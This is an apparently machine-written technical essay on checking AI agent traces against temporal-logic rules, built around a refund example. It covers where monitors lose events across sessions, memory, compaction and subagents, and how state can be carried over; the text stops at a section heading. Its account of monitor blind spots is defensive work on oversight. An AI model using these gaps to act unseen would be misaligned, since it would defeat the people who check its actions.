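# Where an AI agent's trace begins and ends: sessions, memory and subagents

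## What an agent trace is and where it can be cut

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands, sending emails or issuing refunds. People who run agents often want these actions to happen in a certain order. A shop, for example, may require an approval before any refund. The refund alone doesn't show whether the agent followed that rule, so a checker needs a record of what the agent did, in order. This record is called a trace, and it consists mainly of the agent's calls to outside tools and their results. A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether it obeys a rule.

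Engineers usually write these rules in logics that take the trace as given, with a first event and a last one. An agent's work has no predefined start and end. An agent may stop on Monday and continue on Tuesday from its own notes, have half of its history replaced by a summary, or start a second agent and wait for its answer. Someone has to decide which events belong to one trace, and that decision can affect the verdict on whether the agent followed a rule.

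### The agent loop and what surrounds it

Most agents run some version of the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from the user's request and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final answer, whereas Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses it for a single round trip of tool calls and results. Two logs that are both "split by turn" may therefore be divided very differently.

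The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, builds its prompt, and reads and writes its memory. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes control over what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when execution may stop among the harness's jobs. The term is recent and the concept is still settling, so *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) presents its account only as a synthesis of current practice. The harness is the obvious place to record a trace because the tool calls pass through it.

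The working context is what the model receives at a given step. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write it as C = A(I, H, p, q), where I is the standing instructions, H is the history of the current session, p is whatever the harness has fetched from storage, q is the current input, and A is the procedure that combines them. They define a session as a bounded episode of work with its own temporary context. Because H belongs to only one session, work in Monday's session can influence Tuesday's only through something that remains after Monday's session ends, such as a note, a file or a database entry, and only if the harness or the agent fetches it.

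Persistent memory is stored information that a later session can read. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes it as structured note-taking. In the guide's setup, the model reads and writes the notes through a tool, so the reads and writes are events in the trace.

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (the word fragments in which it reads text) per call, and Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls in a single turn could exhaust the limit. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces older parts of the working context with a shorter summary once some threshold is passed. Everything in those parts is summarized, including messages, tool calls, results and earlier summaries. Bolin calls this lossy by design. A gentler method, tool-result clearing, drops old results but keeps the record that each call took place. After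 clearing, a request for approval would still appear in the context, but the answer to it might not.

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, with its own context, to do part of a task. In delegation, the subagent returns a result to its parent and the parent carries on. In a handoff, another agent or session takes over the task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes the two by which agent owns the reply to the user. The specialist owns it after a handoff, while a manager that calls specialists as tools keeps it. Docker's *Handoff Tool* similarly distinguishes a tool that delegates a sub-task and collects the result from one that lets the receiving agent continue the conversation directly with the user.

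### Traces and the operators of LTLf

Anyone recording a trace has to choose what counts as one event. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, keep two records of a session. The event history holds everything that crosses the interface between agent and tools, including tool returns and model inputs. From it they derive a shorter trace with one position per agent action, attaching each tool's result to the call that produced it. "Next" in a rule then means the agent's next action, not the next entry in the event history. The traces below are of this shorter kind and show only the names of the calls.

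The rules are in LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. Its parent, LTL, goes back to a 1977 paper by Pnueli and describes traces that never end. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out what the same formulas mean when the trace stops. A trace, as *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) puts it formally, is a finite sequence of states, each of them the set of basic propositions true at that point. Besides "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the logic has four operators that matter here:

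- X φ (next) is true at an event if there is a following event and φ is true there. On the trace "approve, refund", X refund is true at the first event. At the last event X φ is false for every φ.
- F φ (eventually) is true if φ holds now or at some later event. F refund is true at the start of "approve, refund" and false at the start of "approve, confirm".
- G φ (always) is true if φ holds at every event from now to the end. G ¬refund is true of "approve, confirm".
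- φ U ψ (until) is true if ψ holds now or at some later event and φ holds at every event before that one. ¬refund U approve is true of "lookup, approve, refund" and false of "lookup, refund, approve".

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at the first event. Only X and U are basic: F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. The exact clause for until is that φ U ψ holds at position i if some position j, no earlier than i and no later than the last, satisfies ψ, while every position from i up to but not including j satisfies φ. (De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss swaps the two parts, but their formal clause is the one given here.)

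The meaning of a formula therefore depends partly on where the trace ends. On an infinite trace, G F confirm requires confirmations to keep occurring forever. De Giacomo and Vardi observe that on a finite trace it requires only that the last event be a confirmation. Ending the trace at a different point changes which event that is.

The "next" operator, X, needs care for the same reason. *LeanLTL* (2025), which brings several temporal logics together in the proof assistant Lean, distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of a trace, from a weak next, which is true there. The X above is the strong next.

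### A refund in two sessions

Suppose an assistant handles refunds for a shop and works on one order over two days. Monday's session is "approve, refund", where "approve" is a call to the shop's approval service that came back positive. Tuesday's session is "refund, confirm", where "confirm" is a subagent's message telling the customer about the refund. The shop has three rules.

R1 forbids a refund before approval: (¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund. The formula includes G ¬refund because U ("until") requires the approval to happen at some point. Without it, a session in which the agent only looked up the order would break the rule. Xiao and colleagues use the same formula for a refund that must wait for a policy check.

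R2 requires every refund to be eventually followed by a confirmation: G(refund → F confirm). De Giacomo and Vardi single out formulas of this form as keeping an interesting meaning on finite traces.

R3 allows at most one refund per order: G(refund → ¬X F refund). After any refund, there must not be another one later. The "not" comes before the X because G(refund → X G ¬refund) would fail on "approve, refund", which has only one refund, since strong next is false at the last event. For larger limits a counter is easier, and Xiao and colleagues write "at most two transfers" as a bound on a running count. That count is part of a session's state, so the limit applies per session unless someone carries the count over.

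None of these rules can be checked by looking at one call at a time. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with four rules about order, history and count, including R1's formula. For each rule, they build a trace that violates it even though every call is legitimate on its own, since the same calls also occur in a compliant trace. A guard that checks each call separately misses all four violations.

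The table shows the verdict for each session alone, for the two sessions joined in order, and for the joined trace as seen by a monitor that receives nothing from inside the subagent.

| Rule | Monday alone: approve, refund | Tuesday alone: refund, confirm | Joined: approve, refund, refund, confirm | Joined, subagent hidden: approve, refund, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no refund before approval | holds | fails | holds | holds |
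| R2, every refund later confirmed | fails | holds | holds | fails |
| R3, at most one refund | holds | holds | fails | fails |

R1 fails on Tuesday's trace because the first event is a refund and Monday's approval is not in that trace. This is a false alarm, since the joined trace obeys R1, but only because R1 lets one approval cover every later refund. A shop that wanted a new approval for each refund would need a stricter formula, and the joined trace would violate it.

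R2 gives a false alarm on Monday because the confirmation doesn't come until Tuesday. (The theory of unfinished traces deals with whether a trace that may still continue can be said to "fail".) On the joined trace, Tuesday's single confirmation satisfies the rule for both refunds, since F requires only some later confirmation. Hiding the subagent makes R2 fail again, even though the record includes both days.

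R3 has the opposite problem, a missed violation, in which every piece passes although the whole breaks the rule. Each day contains one refund and passes, but the customer has been refunded twice. This error is more worrying than a false alarm, which at least prompts somebody to look. However, joining more events does not by itself prevent errors. The example covers only one order, so "refund" always means a refund of that order. If the assistant had paid one refund on each of two orders, a trace that mixed them would break R3 although the agent had done nothing wrong.

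### Four kinds of cut

A trace boundary is a point where a monitor ends one trace and starts another, or stops receiving events. Boundaries can naturally fall at four places in an agent's work: when a session ends, when information passes through memory, when the context is compacted, and when the agent delegates or hands off a task. All four can occur in the same system. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness that loads persistent memory into the system prompt at the start, checks the context length against a compaction threshold in the last phase of its loop, and gives the model tools to start, list, wait for and terminate subagents.

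Where a session ends is partly the developer's choice. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* defines a session as the conversation history that the company's development kit accumulates while an agent works. A developer can continue the latest session, resume an older one by its identifier, or fork one, which creates a new session with a copy of the old history. The same refund on Tuesday could therefore be recorded in a second session or in a longer version of Monday's. Forks complicate the lifetime trace, the record of all sessions of one agent joined in order. Suppose a developer forks a session just after the approval, and the agent pays a refund in each branch. Both histories show "approve, refund" and satisfy R3, but the shop has paid twice. Anyone who joins the two histories must also avoid counting the shared approval twice.

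Memory carries information into a later session without the event that produced it. Monday's agent might write "refund approved" in a notes file, and Tuesday's agent might read it. Tuesday's trace then contains a file read where R1 requires an approval, and whoever runs the monitor must decide whether the note counts as an approval. The note may also differ from the event it reports, because information can be transformed or summarised before it is stored, as Xie and colleagues observe.

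Compaction cuts the trace within a single session. The approval may drop out of the model's working context, so a monitor that reads that context can't see it, while a log that the harness writes event by event still contains it. Developers using Anthropic's kit can locate the cut because the kit emits an event named "compact_boundary" after each compaction. It can be harder to tell what the summary kept. In Codex, according to Bolin, the compacted history now includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation, and a monitor cannot read that item.

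Delegation produces the last column of the table. *Subagents in the SDK*, from Anthropic, explains that a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent. The kit stores the subagent's transcript in a separate file. On Tuesday the main conversation would contain the call that started the subagent and a report that the customer had been told, but no "confirm" event. Messages from inside a subagent carry the identifier of the call that started it, so a monitor that receives them can restore the missing event. A handoff cuts the trace between the work before the transfer and the work after it. In OpenAI's example, a triage agent can pass a conversation to a refund agent. If the approval came while the triage agent was in charge, a monitor that follows only the refund agent gets Tuesday's trace, and R1 fails.

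## Theory: what a verdict means when the trace stops

In the refund example, R2 (every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation) fails on Monday's session because the verdict treats "approve, refund" as a finished trace. If the work was going to continue on Tuesday, the confirmation could still come, and "fails" was premature on Monday evening. The events recorded on Monday are the same in both cases, so a logic needs an assumption about what may follow the last event before it can give a verdict.

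### Traces that end and traces that go on

Pnueli's LTL assumes another event always follows, so there is always time left for an "eventually" to be satisfied. Strong and weak next also mean the same thing, since they differ only at a last event. LTLf assumes there is a last event and the monitor has seen it. De Giacomo and Vardi identify that event with the formula ¬X true ("there is no next event"), which is never true on an infinite trace.

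A monitor that runs alongside an agent has seen finitely many events and more may come, so it fits neither picture. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, recommend keeping the infinite traces anyway, arguing that only the observation is finite while the system goes on. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, study business processes, where people expect every case to end. They therefore treat the events so far as the beginning of an unknown but finite trace. This seems the better fit for an agent that handles one order, because the order will eventually be closed. An assistant that runs indefinitely is closer to the infinite picture.

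Treating a trace as finite or infinite can change the verdict. Suppose the shop wants a refund never to be the agent's last action, written as G(refund → X true). The formula is trivially true on infinite traces, so a monitor that assumes an infinite continuation may report success before the agent has done anything. If Monday's session is complete, it breaks the rule because its last action is a refund.

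### Three verdicts, then four

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, argue that a logic with only "true" and "false" must sometimes answer prematurely. Their three-valued logic, LTL3, considers every way in which the trace might continue. Write u for the events so far:

- The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of u satisfies the rule. Then u is a good prefix.
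- The verdict is "false" if no infinite continuation of u satisfies the rule. Then u is a bad prefix.
- Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

"True" and "false" are final here, since no later event can change them.

On Monday, R2 is inconclusive after both "approve" and "refund", because the agent may go on to confirm every refund or to pay one and never confirm it. Amjad and colleagues give a short proof that rules of this form stay inconclusive forever. Any finite trace can be followed by only confirmations, so that every refund has a later confirmation and R2 holds, or by only refunds, so that R2 fails. No finite trace is therefore a good or a bad prefix for R2, and a monitor would report "inconclusive" after every event, however long it ran.

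Rules like R2 are common in practice, and Bauer and colleagues call this outcome "quite ugly". Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, keeps the verdicts true and false but splits the inconclusive verdict into presumably true and presumably false, depending on whether the rule would hold under the finite-trace logic if the trace ended now. For traces that will end, De Giacomo and colleagues define the corresponding verdicts as permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. (They write "temporary" for "current".) R2 is currently satisfied after Monday's "approve" and currently violated after "refund". A confirmation would make it currently satisfied again.

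A small machine can compute these verdicts. For R2 it needs two states, "nothing pending" and "confirmation pending". A refund moves it into the second state, a confirmation moves it back, and other events leave it where it is. A trace satisfies R2 if it stops with nothing pending and violates R2 if it stops with a confirmation pending. A verdict is permanent if stopping in every state the machine can still reach would give the same verdict. R2's machine can move from either state to the other, so neither verdict is ever permanent. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a construction of this kind gives the right verdict for every LTLf formula.

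Amjad and colleagues object that the two provisional verdicts are ad hoc. Their example is a rule that a flashing light must be on infinitely often. Under RV-LTL, the verdict is "presumably true" if the observation stops while the light is on and "presumably false" if it stops a moment later, when the light is off, although the light works equally well in both cases. The verdict on R2 also depends on where the observation stops, but "currently violated" is informative there because it means that a particular refund has no confirmation yet. The objection seems to apply more to rules such as G F confirm than to R2.

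### Weak, neutral and strong readings

Hardware engineers met the same problem in simulations that stop before the circuit has finished its work. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes a maximal path, whose last state has no successor, from a truncated path, which may have been cut off. It keeps the two truth values and offers three ways of reading a formula on a truncated path. In the weak reading, the formula holds if nothing so far has violated it. In the strong reading, it holds only if everything needed to establish it has already happened. The neutral reading is the ordinary finite-trace one and treats the path as complete.

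The weak and strong definitions depend on which formulas hold on the empty remainder after the last event. Every formula holds there under the weak reading, and none does under the strong reading. Negation switches between the two readings, which prevents a contradiction. F confirm therefore holds weakly on every finite trace, because the confirmation may come after the trace stops. A formula that begins with G never holds strongly on a finite trace, because a violation may come later.

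R2 holds on the trace "approve, refund" under the weak reading and fails under the other two. The table compares these readings with the three-valued and four-valued verdicts. Its last row shows what would have happened if the confirmation had still come on Monday.

| Events so far | Weak | Neutral (LTLf) | Strong | Three-valued | Four-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | holds | holds | fails | inconclusive | currently satisfied |
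| approve, refund | holds | fails | fails | inconclusive | currently violated |
| approve, refund, confirm | holds | holds | fails | inconclusive | currently satisfied |

The verdict depends on what the agent does only in the neutral and four-valued columns. In the strong column, R2 fails even when every refund has its confirmation, because a further refund might follow. A developer who wants to know whether a session went on long enough to meet all its obligations should therefore use the neutral reading for a rule like R2.

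The discussion so far concerns traces cut off at the end, but a trace may also have a gap in the middle, as when a monitor receives nothing from a subagent. *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths* (Fisman and Kugler, 2018) extends the approach to paths with missing segments.

### Which rules a monitor can settle early

For many rules, the end of the trace matters much less. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that makes the violation certain whatever happens next. R1 (no refund before approval) and R3 are safety properties. A rule is a co-safety property if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, meaning a finite beginning that makes satisfaction certain. "The customer receives at least one confirmation", F confirm, is an example, because the first confirmation satisfies the rule whatever happens next.

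| Rule | Type | Permanently violated before the end? | Permanently satisfied before the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no refund before approval | safety | yes, at a refund with no earlier approval | yes, at an approval with no earlier refund |
| R3, at most one refund | safety | yes, at the second refund | no |
| F confirm, at least one confirmation | co-safety | no | yes, at the first confirmation |
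| R2, every refund later confirmed | neither | no | no |

None of these rules can reach all four verdicts. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) reports the same of most of the patterns it tabulates from DECLARE, a rule language for business processes.

"Permanently" means only that future events can't change the verdict. R1's false alarm on Tuesday's session is a permanent violation, so it stands no matter how we interpret the end of the trace. Handling endings better doesn't help when the beginning of a trace is missing, because that problem is about how to join sessions.

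R2 isn't the only rule that no finite prefix can settle. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, give the rule that some event occurs only finitely often, for instance that refunds to a certain account eventually stop. Whoever accepts after a finite trace will be wrong if the refunds then go on forever, and whoever rejects will be wrong if there is never another. (If the trace is certain to end, the rule is trivially true, since a finite trace contains only finitely many refunds.)

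Roughly, a rule is monitorable if watching the system can lead to a final verdict. Aceto and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition. The weakest version that Amjad and colleagues discuss requires only that the rule have at least one good or bad prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart require that a final verdict remain possible whatever has happened so far. Consider the rule "the second event is an approval, or confirmations keep coming forever". It passes the weak test because an approval as the second event settles it. It fails the stricter test because no later event can settle it if the second event is anything else. Every safety or co-safety property passes both tests, and R2 fails both.

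These results assume that another event will always come, which is questionable for agents. Aceto and colleagues allow traces to be finite or infinite, and show that no monitor with final verdicts can detect every violation and every satisfaction of a rule unless the rule is trivial. This is because the agent might stop before doing anything. If doing nothing obeys the rule, the monitor has to accept the empty trace, and because its verdicts are final, it has to accept everything that follows. If doing nothing breaks the rule, it has to reject everything. One way round this is to add an explicit "end" event to the trace, which lets the monitor wait before giving a verdict, but somebody then has to decide when to write that event.

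### Should a session's end close the obligation?

The obvious place for the "end" event is the end of a session. When Monday's session ends, R2 has a pending obligation, which is an event that is now required but hasn't happened yet. A monitor reports a violation if it closes the trace there, but gives no final verdict if it leaves the trace open.

The case for closing is that somebody gets a definite answer while it is still useful. If the agent crashed after the refund or forgot the customer, there may be no Tuesday session in which to put things right. A developer who replays a thousand recorded sessions as a test also needs each one to pass or fail. If R2 is left open, a three-valued monitor gives an agent that never confirms any refund the same verdict as an agent that confirms them all.

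However, where a session ends often depends on how the developer arranged the work. If the developer had resumed Monday's session instead of starting a new one, the same events would have raised no alarm. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2018), in *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces*, illustrate the problem using a rule of R2's form, that every request must eventually be granted. They compare two seven-step traces. One has requests at steps 1 and 4 and a single grant at step 3. The other has requests at steps 1, 4 and 7 and grants at steps 3 and 6. Under the usual finite-trace reading, both violate the rule, although the second system looks healthy and the recording merely stopped as a request came in. Under the three-valued reading, both are inconclusive, so that reading doesn't separate them either.

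Bartocci and colleagues propose judging an open request by comparing how long it has waited with the longest earlier wait in the trace. In the first trace, the open request has waited three steps and the earlier maximum is two, so the monitor reports a presumed violation. In the second, the request has only just arrived, so the monitor reports that the grant will presumably come. This is a sensible guess for a system with regular waiting times. It helps less with Monday's session, which contains one refund and no earlier wait to compare it with.

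A rule can also close the obligation in the agent's favour. Eisner and colleagues observe that a hardware reset cancels anything still due, which matches the weak reading. They introduce an operator that writes this into the rule. `R2 trunc_w end` is true if R2 holds on the whole trace, or if R2 holds weakly on the part before some "end" event. Monday's session followed by "end" would pass. That may be right for an order the customer has withdrawn, but as a general policy for R2 it would excuse every missing confirmation.

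The better policy probably depends on whether anyone can still send the confirmation. If no later session will touch the order, the end of the session should close the obligation. If a later session might, "currently violated" is the more accurate report, and the pending confirmation has to stay on record for the next session.

A shop could also restrict when a session may end. De Giacomo and colleagues allow one rule to apply only while another has a given verdict, so the shop could forbid the event "end session" while R2 is currently violated. An agent that tries to finish on Monday without a confirmation would then break a rule at a definite point. This works for agents that end their own sessions but not for ones that crash, since a crash may leave no event to check.

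### Deadlines

A list of open obligations with no expiry date is easy to ignore. The underlying difficulty is that "eventually" in R2 sets no limit, and a deadline supplies one. If the confirmation has to come within two events of the refund, the rule becomes

G(refund → (confirm ∨ X confirm ∨ X X confirm)).

Now "approve, refund, lookup, lookup" is a bad prefix that nothing the agent does afterwards can repair. The rule has become a safety property. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) describes a fragment of LTL in which every violation of a formula has a bad prefix, so a formula's form can show that it is a safety property. The fragment contains basic propositions and their negations, combined with "and", "or", next and an operator called release, but not until. (φ R ψ, "φ releases ψ", means that ψ stays true up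 to and including the point where φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does.) R2 is outside the fragment because it uses F, which abbreviates an until, but the version with a deadline needs only next and G, and G can be written with release.

Counting in events has a weakness, however. Monday's session stops at the refund, so the two further events never arrive and the verdict stays inconclusive. If the monitor treats the session as complete, the old choice returns: with strong next the rule fails, and with weak next it holds. A deadline for agents therefore usually has to refer to a clock, and the clock has to appear in the trace. Suppose a scheduler adds an event "deadline" 24 hours after a refund. The rule can then say that no deadline may arrive before the confirmation:

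G(refund → (confirm R ¬deadline)).

This is also in the safe fragment. If the confirmation comes on Tuesday within the 24 hours, the later deadline event causes no violation. If no confirmation has come before the deadline event, "approve, refund, deadline" is a bad prefix and the monitor can report a final violation, even though the agent did nothing on Tuesday.

The formula works only if the monitor keeps running after the session closes and the scheduler is reliable, because the rule can't be broken if the deadline event never arrives. When an order has several refunds, each deadline also needs a label linking it to its refund. Otherwise, in "refund, confirm, refund, deadline", the first refund's deadline would count against the second refund, which may still have hours left.

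A deadline also changes the rule. A confirmation on Wednesday satisfies R2 but breaks the 24-hour version, so a limit that is too short brings the false alarms back. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a system in which any fixed limit is too short for some run, because an observer always finds out about an error eventually but may have to wait arbitrarily long. This matters little for R2, since a shop that asks for an eventual confirmation is unlikely to mean one that arrives after three years. The 24-hour rule is probably closer to what the shop wanted.

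The shop can also attach a consequence to a final violation. De Giacomo and colleagues describe compensation rules, which come into force when another rule becomes permanently violated. For example, the shop might require staff to write to the customer once the deadline has passed. If such a rule were attached to the original R2, it would never take effect while the trace was still running.

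## Theory: when checking each session separately gives the right answer

In the refund example, checking Monday and Tuesday separately produced false alarms for R1 and R2 and a missed violation for R3. Knowing which rules are safety properties doesn't help predict which error occurs, since R1 and R3 are both safety properties but produced opposite errors. The kind of error depends on whether obedient traces stay obedient when they are joined or cut up.

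### Two closure conditions

Let L be the set of finite traces that obey a rule. For R3, L contains every trace with at most one refund. *A Cut-Free Sequent Calculus for the Analysis of Finite-Trace Properties* (2025) likewise defines a trace property as any set of traces, so the argument below also applies to rules not written in LTLf. Suppose an agent's lifetime trace w consists of the sessions w₁, w₂, …, wₖ in order, each with at least one event. Separate checks pass the agent if every wᵢ is in L, but the correct verdict depends on whether w is in L.

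L is closed under concatenation if joining two traces in L always gives a trace in L. **Separate checks catch every violation if and only if L is closed under concatenation.** Suppose L is closed and every session passes. Then w₁w₂ is in L, so w₁w₂w₃ is too, and so on up to w, so w does not break the rule. If L is not closed, it contains traces u and v such that uv is outside L. An agent whose two sessions are u and v passes both checks but breaks the rule.

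L is closed under taking contiguous pieces if every unbroken stretch of a trace in L is also in L. For example, "approve, refund" is an unbroken stretch of "lookup, approve, refund", but "lookup, refund" is not, because it skips "approve". **Separate checks never raise a false alarm exactly when L is closed under taking contiguous pieces.** Every session is a contiguous piece of the lifetime trace, so under this condition, if the lifetime trace is in L, every session is too. If the condition fails, some trace xvy is in L while its piece v is not. An agent whose sessions are x, v and y (leaving out x or y if empty) then obeys the rule, but the check on v fails.

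"Never" here covers every possible way of dividing the work, so a rule that fails one of the conditions can still give the right verdict on a particular pair of sessions.

Both facts follow from the definitions. Research on enforcing security policies uses ideas close to the first condition, but for a different purpose. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, describe transactional properties, where a valid run is any number of valid transactions in a row. On finite traces, such a rule is closed under concatenation, because joining two sequences of valid transactions gives another sequence of valid transactions. They study what a monitor can enforce when it can hold back a program's actions and release them later. Bielova and Massacci (2012) similarly treat good executions as repeated iterations, so that an enforcement mechanism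 can remove a bad iteration without dropping the whole execution. In both cases the policy determines where a transaction or iteration ends, whereas a session can end anywhere, including halfway through a refund.

### Which rules go wrong, and how

The table applies the two conditions to the shop's rules and some others. The others include the rule that an agent must never edit a file after closing it, G(close → G ¬edit), and the 24-hour version of R2, in which a scheduler's "deadline" event must not arrive before the confirmation.

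| Rule | Closed under concatenation? | Closed under taking pieces? | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no refund before approval | yes | no: "approve, refund" contains "refund" | false alarm |
| R2, every refund later confirmed | yes | no: "refund, confirm" contains "refund" | false alarm |
| At least one confirmation | yes | no: "lookup, confirm" contains "lookup" | false alarm |
| R3, at most one refund | no: "refund" + "refund" | yes | missed violation |
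| No edit after the file is closed | no: "close" + "edit" | yes | missed violation |
| R2 with a 24-hour deadline | no: "refund" + "deadline" | yes | missed violation |
| Exactly one refund | no: "refund" + "refund" | no: "lookup, refund" contains "lookup" | both |
| Never call the delete tool | yes | yes | none |

The "yes" entries are easy to verify. For R1, join two obedient traces. If the first contains an approval, no refund comes before it, and it also precedes everything in the second trace. If the first contains no approval, it contains no refund either, so the joined trace is obedient because the second one is. For R2, each refund has its confirmation within its own trace, and joining the traces can't remove it. R3 is closed under taking pieces because a piece can't contain more refunds than the whole.

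R1 and the file rule both concern the order of two events. A monitor that has no record of earlier events is too strict on R1, where an earlier event permits a later one, and too lenient on the file rule, where an earlier event forbids a later one. Checking whether the earlier event permits or forbids the later one is often the quickest way to tell which error to expect from a rule about the past.

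Less obviously, a shop that adds the deadline and keeps checking sessions separately replaces R2's false alarm with a missed violation. On Monday the deadline hasn't arrived, so the session passes. On Tuesday it arrives in a session with no refund, and that session passes too.

The second condition explains why R1 failed on Tuesday and R2 failed on Monday in the table of verdicts for the refund example. Dropping events from the end of a trace and then from the beginning can produce any contiguous piece of it. Dropping events from the end can't cause a violation of R1, because R1 is a safety property, but dropping them from the beginning can, because the approval may be there. R2 still holds after events are dropped from the beginning, because each remaining refund is still followed by its confirmation, but it may fail if they are dropped from the end. False alarms for R1 can therefore occur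 in any session except the first, and those for R2 in any session except the last.

Separate checks are still useful when only one condition holds. If every session passes R1, the lifetime trace obeys R1, so a developer needs to join sessions only when one of them fails. With R3, only failures are reliable. Two refunds in one session are a violation whatever happened in other sessions, but a thousand sessions with one refund each may include any number of repeated refunds. The second situation takes more work, at least if most sessions pass, because the developer has to look again at every session that passed.

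Few rules satisfy both conditions. Suppose L does. Any single event in one of its traces is a piece of an obedient trace, so it is an obedient trace on its own. Joining obedient traces gives another obedient trace, so every sequence of these events is obedient too. The rule is therefore just a list of permitted events, like "never call the delete tool" or "never refund more than $50 in one call". If a session can end anywhere, checking each session separately always gives the right answer only for rules that a guard could enforce by looking at one call at a time.

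Ligatti and colleagues call a policy a property only if one can decide it by looking at each execution individually. Their example of a policy that isn't a property requires the cryptographic keys used across all executions to be uniformly distributed. If the shop counts each session as a separate execution, "at most one refund per order" isn't a property either, because it depends on several executions together, so a better monitor for single sessions wouldn't help. Counting the whole order as one execution makes the policy a property again.

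### Ending sessions only at safe points

Forbidding a session to end while R2 is currently violated, as proposed earlier, would also prevent R2's false alarms at a boundary. The framework by Xiao and colleagues does something similar. When a session ends, the framework sends the agent a message about every pending obligation, and any obligation that stays unmet becomes a failure. This works for a confirmation that the agent could send at once, but not for one that has to wait until Tuesday for the bank.

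There may also be no safe point. Ligatti and colleagues consider a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. It opens resources 1 and 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, closes 3, and so on. The program eventually closes every resource, but after its first action at least one is always open. An assistant that starts the next customer's refund before confirming the previous one follows the same pattern. Its sessions would have no safe ending for R2 unless the monitor kept a separate trace for each order.

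The monitor could also hold back the refund until the confirmation is ready and then release both, as a database does with a transaction. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't do this with an action that needs an outside system, such as sending an email whose reply the program needs to continue. A refund has the same problem if the agent needs the payment service's answer before it can write the confirmation.

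R3 gains nothing from either method. Once an order has had a refund, every later boundary makes the monitor forget it.

### Carrying the monitor state over the boundary

The general remedy is to start Tuesday's monitor in the state where Monday's stopped, which doesn't require Monday's full trace. The monitor for R3 is a machine with three states: "no refund", "one refund" and "violated". A refund moves it from "no refund" to "one refund", and from "one refund" to "violated", which it never leaves. All other events leave the state unchanged. The first two states are accepting, meaning that a trace ending in either one obeys R3.

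Any monitor for R3 needs at least three states, because it has to distinguish traces with no refunds, traces with one refund, and traces that have already broken the rule. The first two need separate states because a first refund is allowed, while a second would break the rule.

Bollig defines how such a machine reads a whole trace. Write δ(q, a) for the state it reaches from q on event a. The extended function δ\* satisfies δ\*(q, ε) = q for the empty trace ε, and δ\*(q, wa) = δ(δ\*(q, w), a) for a trace w followed by the event a. A session w therefore acts as a function from states to states, f_w(q) = δ\*(q, w), which gives the final state for every possible starting state. Because the machine reads one event at a time, reading u and then v is the same as reading uv:

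f_uv(q) = f_v(f_u(q)).

Monday's session is "approve, refund" and Tuesday's is "refund, confirm". Each contains one refund, so for R3 they give the same function:

| Starting state | After Monday's session | After Tuesday's session | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| no refund | one refund | one refund | violated |
| one refund | violated | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

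If the monitor resets on Tuesday, it starts in "no refund", finishes in "one refund" and accepts. If it continues from Monday's final state, "one refund", it moves to "violated" at Tuesday's first event.

Carrying the state also removes R1's false alarm. The machine for R1 has the states "waiting for approval", "approved" and "violated". Monday's session moves it from "waiting for approval" to "approved". Tuesday's session would move it to "violated" if the machine were still waiting for approval, but it starts in "approved" and stays there. With R2, the state carried over from Monday is "confirmation pending", and Tuesday's confirmation clears it. In each case the final state is the one a single uninterrupted monitor would have reached. Neither kind of error can therefore occur for any rule a finite machine can check, provided the monitor sees every event in order.

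When sessions arrive one after another, storing the current state is enough. The whole function is useful when someone checks sessions before knowing what came earlier, for example when many computers replay a year of recorded sessions at once. Each computer runs the machine from every starting state and returns a function that maps each starting state to an ending state. Composing these functions in session order gives the verdict.

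These functions usually take little space to store. A machine with n states has at most nⁿ of them, because each of the n starting states can lead to any of n final states. R3 has three states, so the limit is 27, but only three functions ever occur: one for sessions with no refund, one for sessions with one refund and one for sessions with more. R1 also uses three of its 27, because only the first approval or refund in a session matters. An approval makes later refunds harmless, and a refund without approval makes later approvals useless. The limit grows very quickly with n, but each function is only a list of n final states, and there is no need to store all the possible functions.

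### What the stored state must contain

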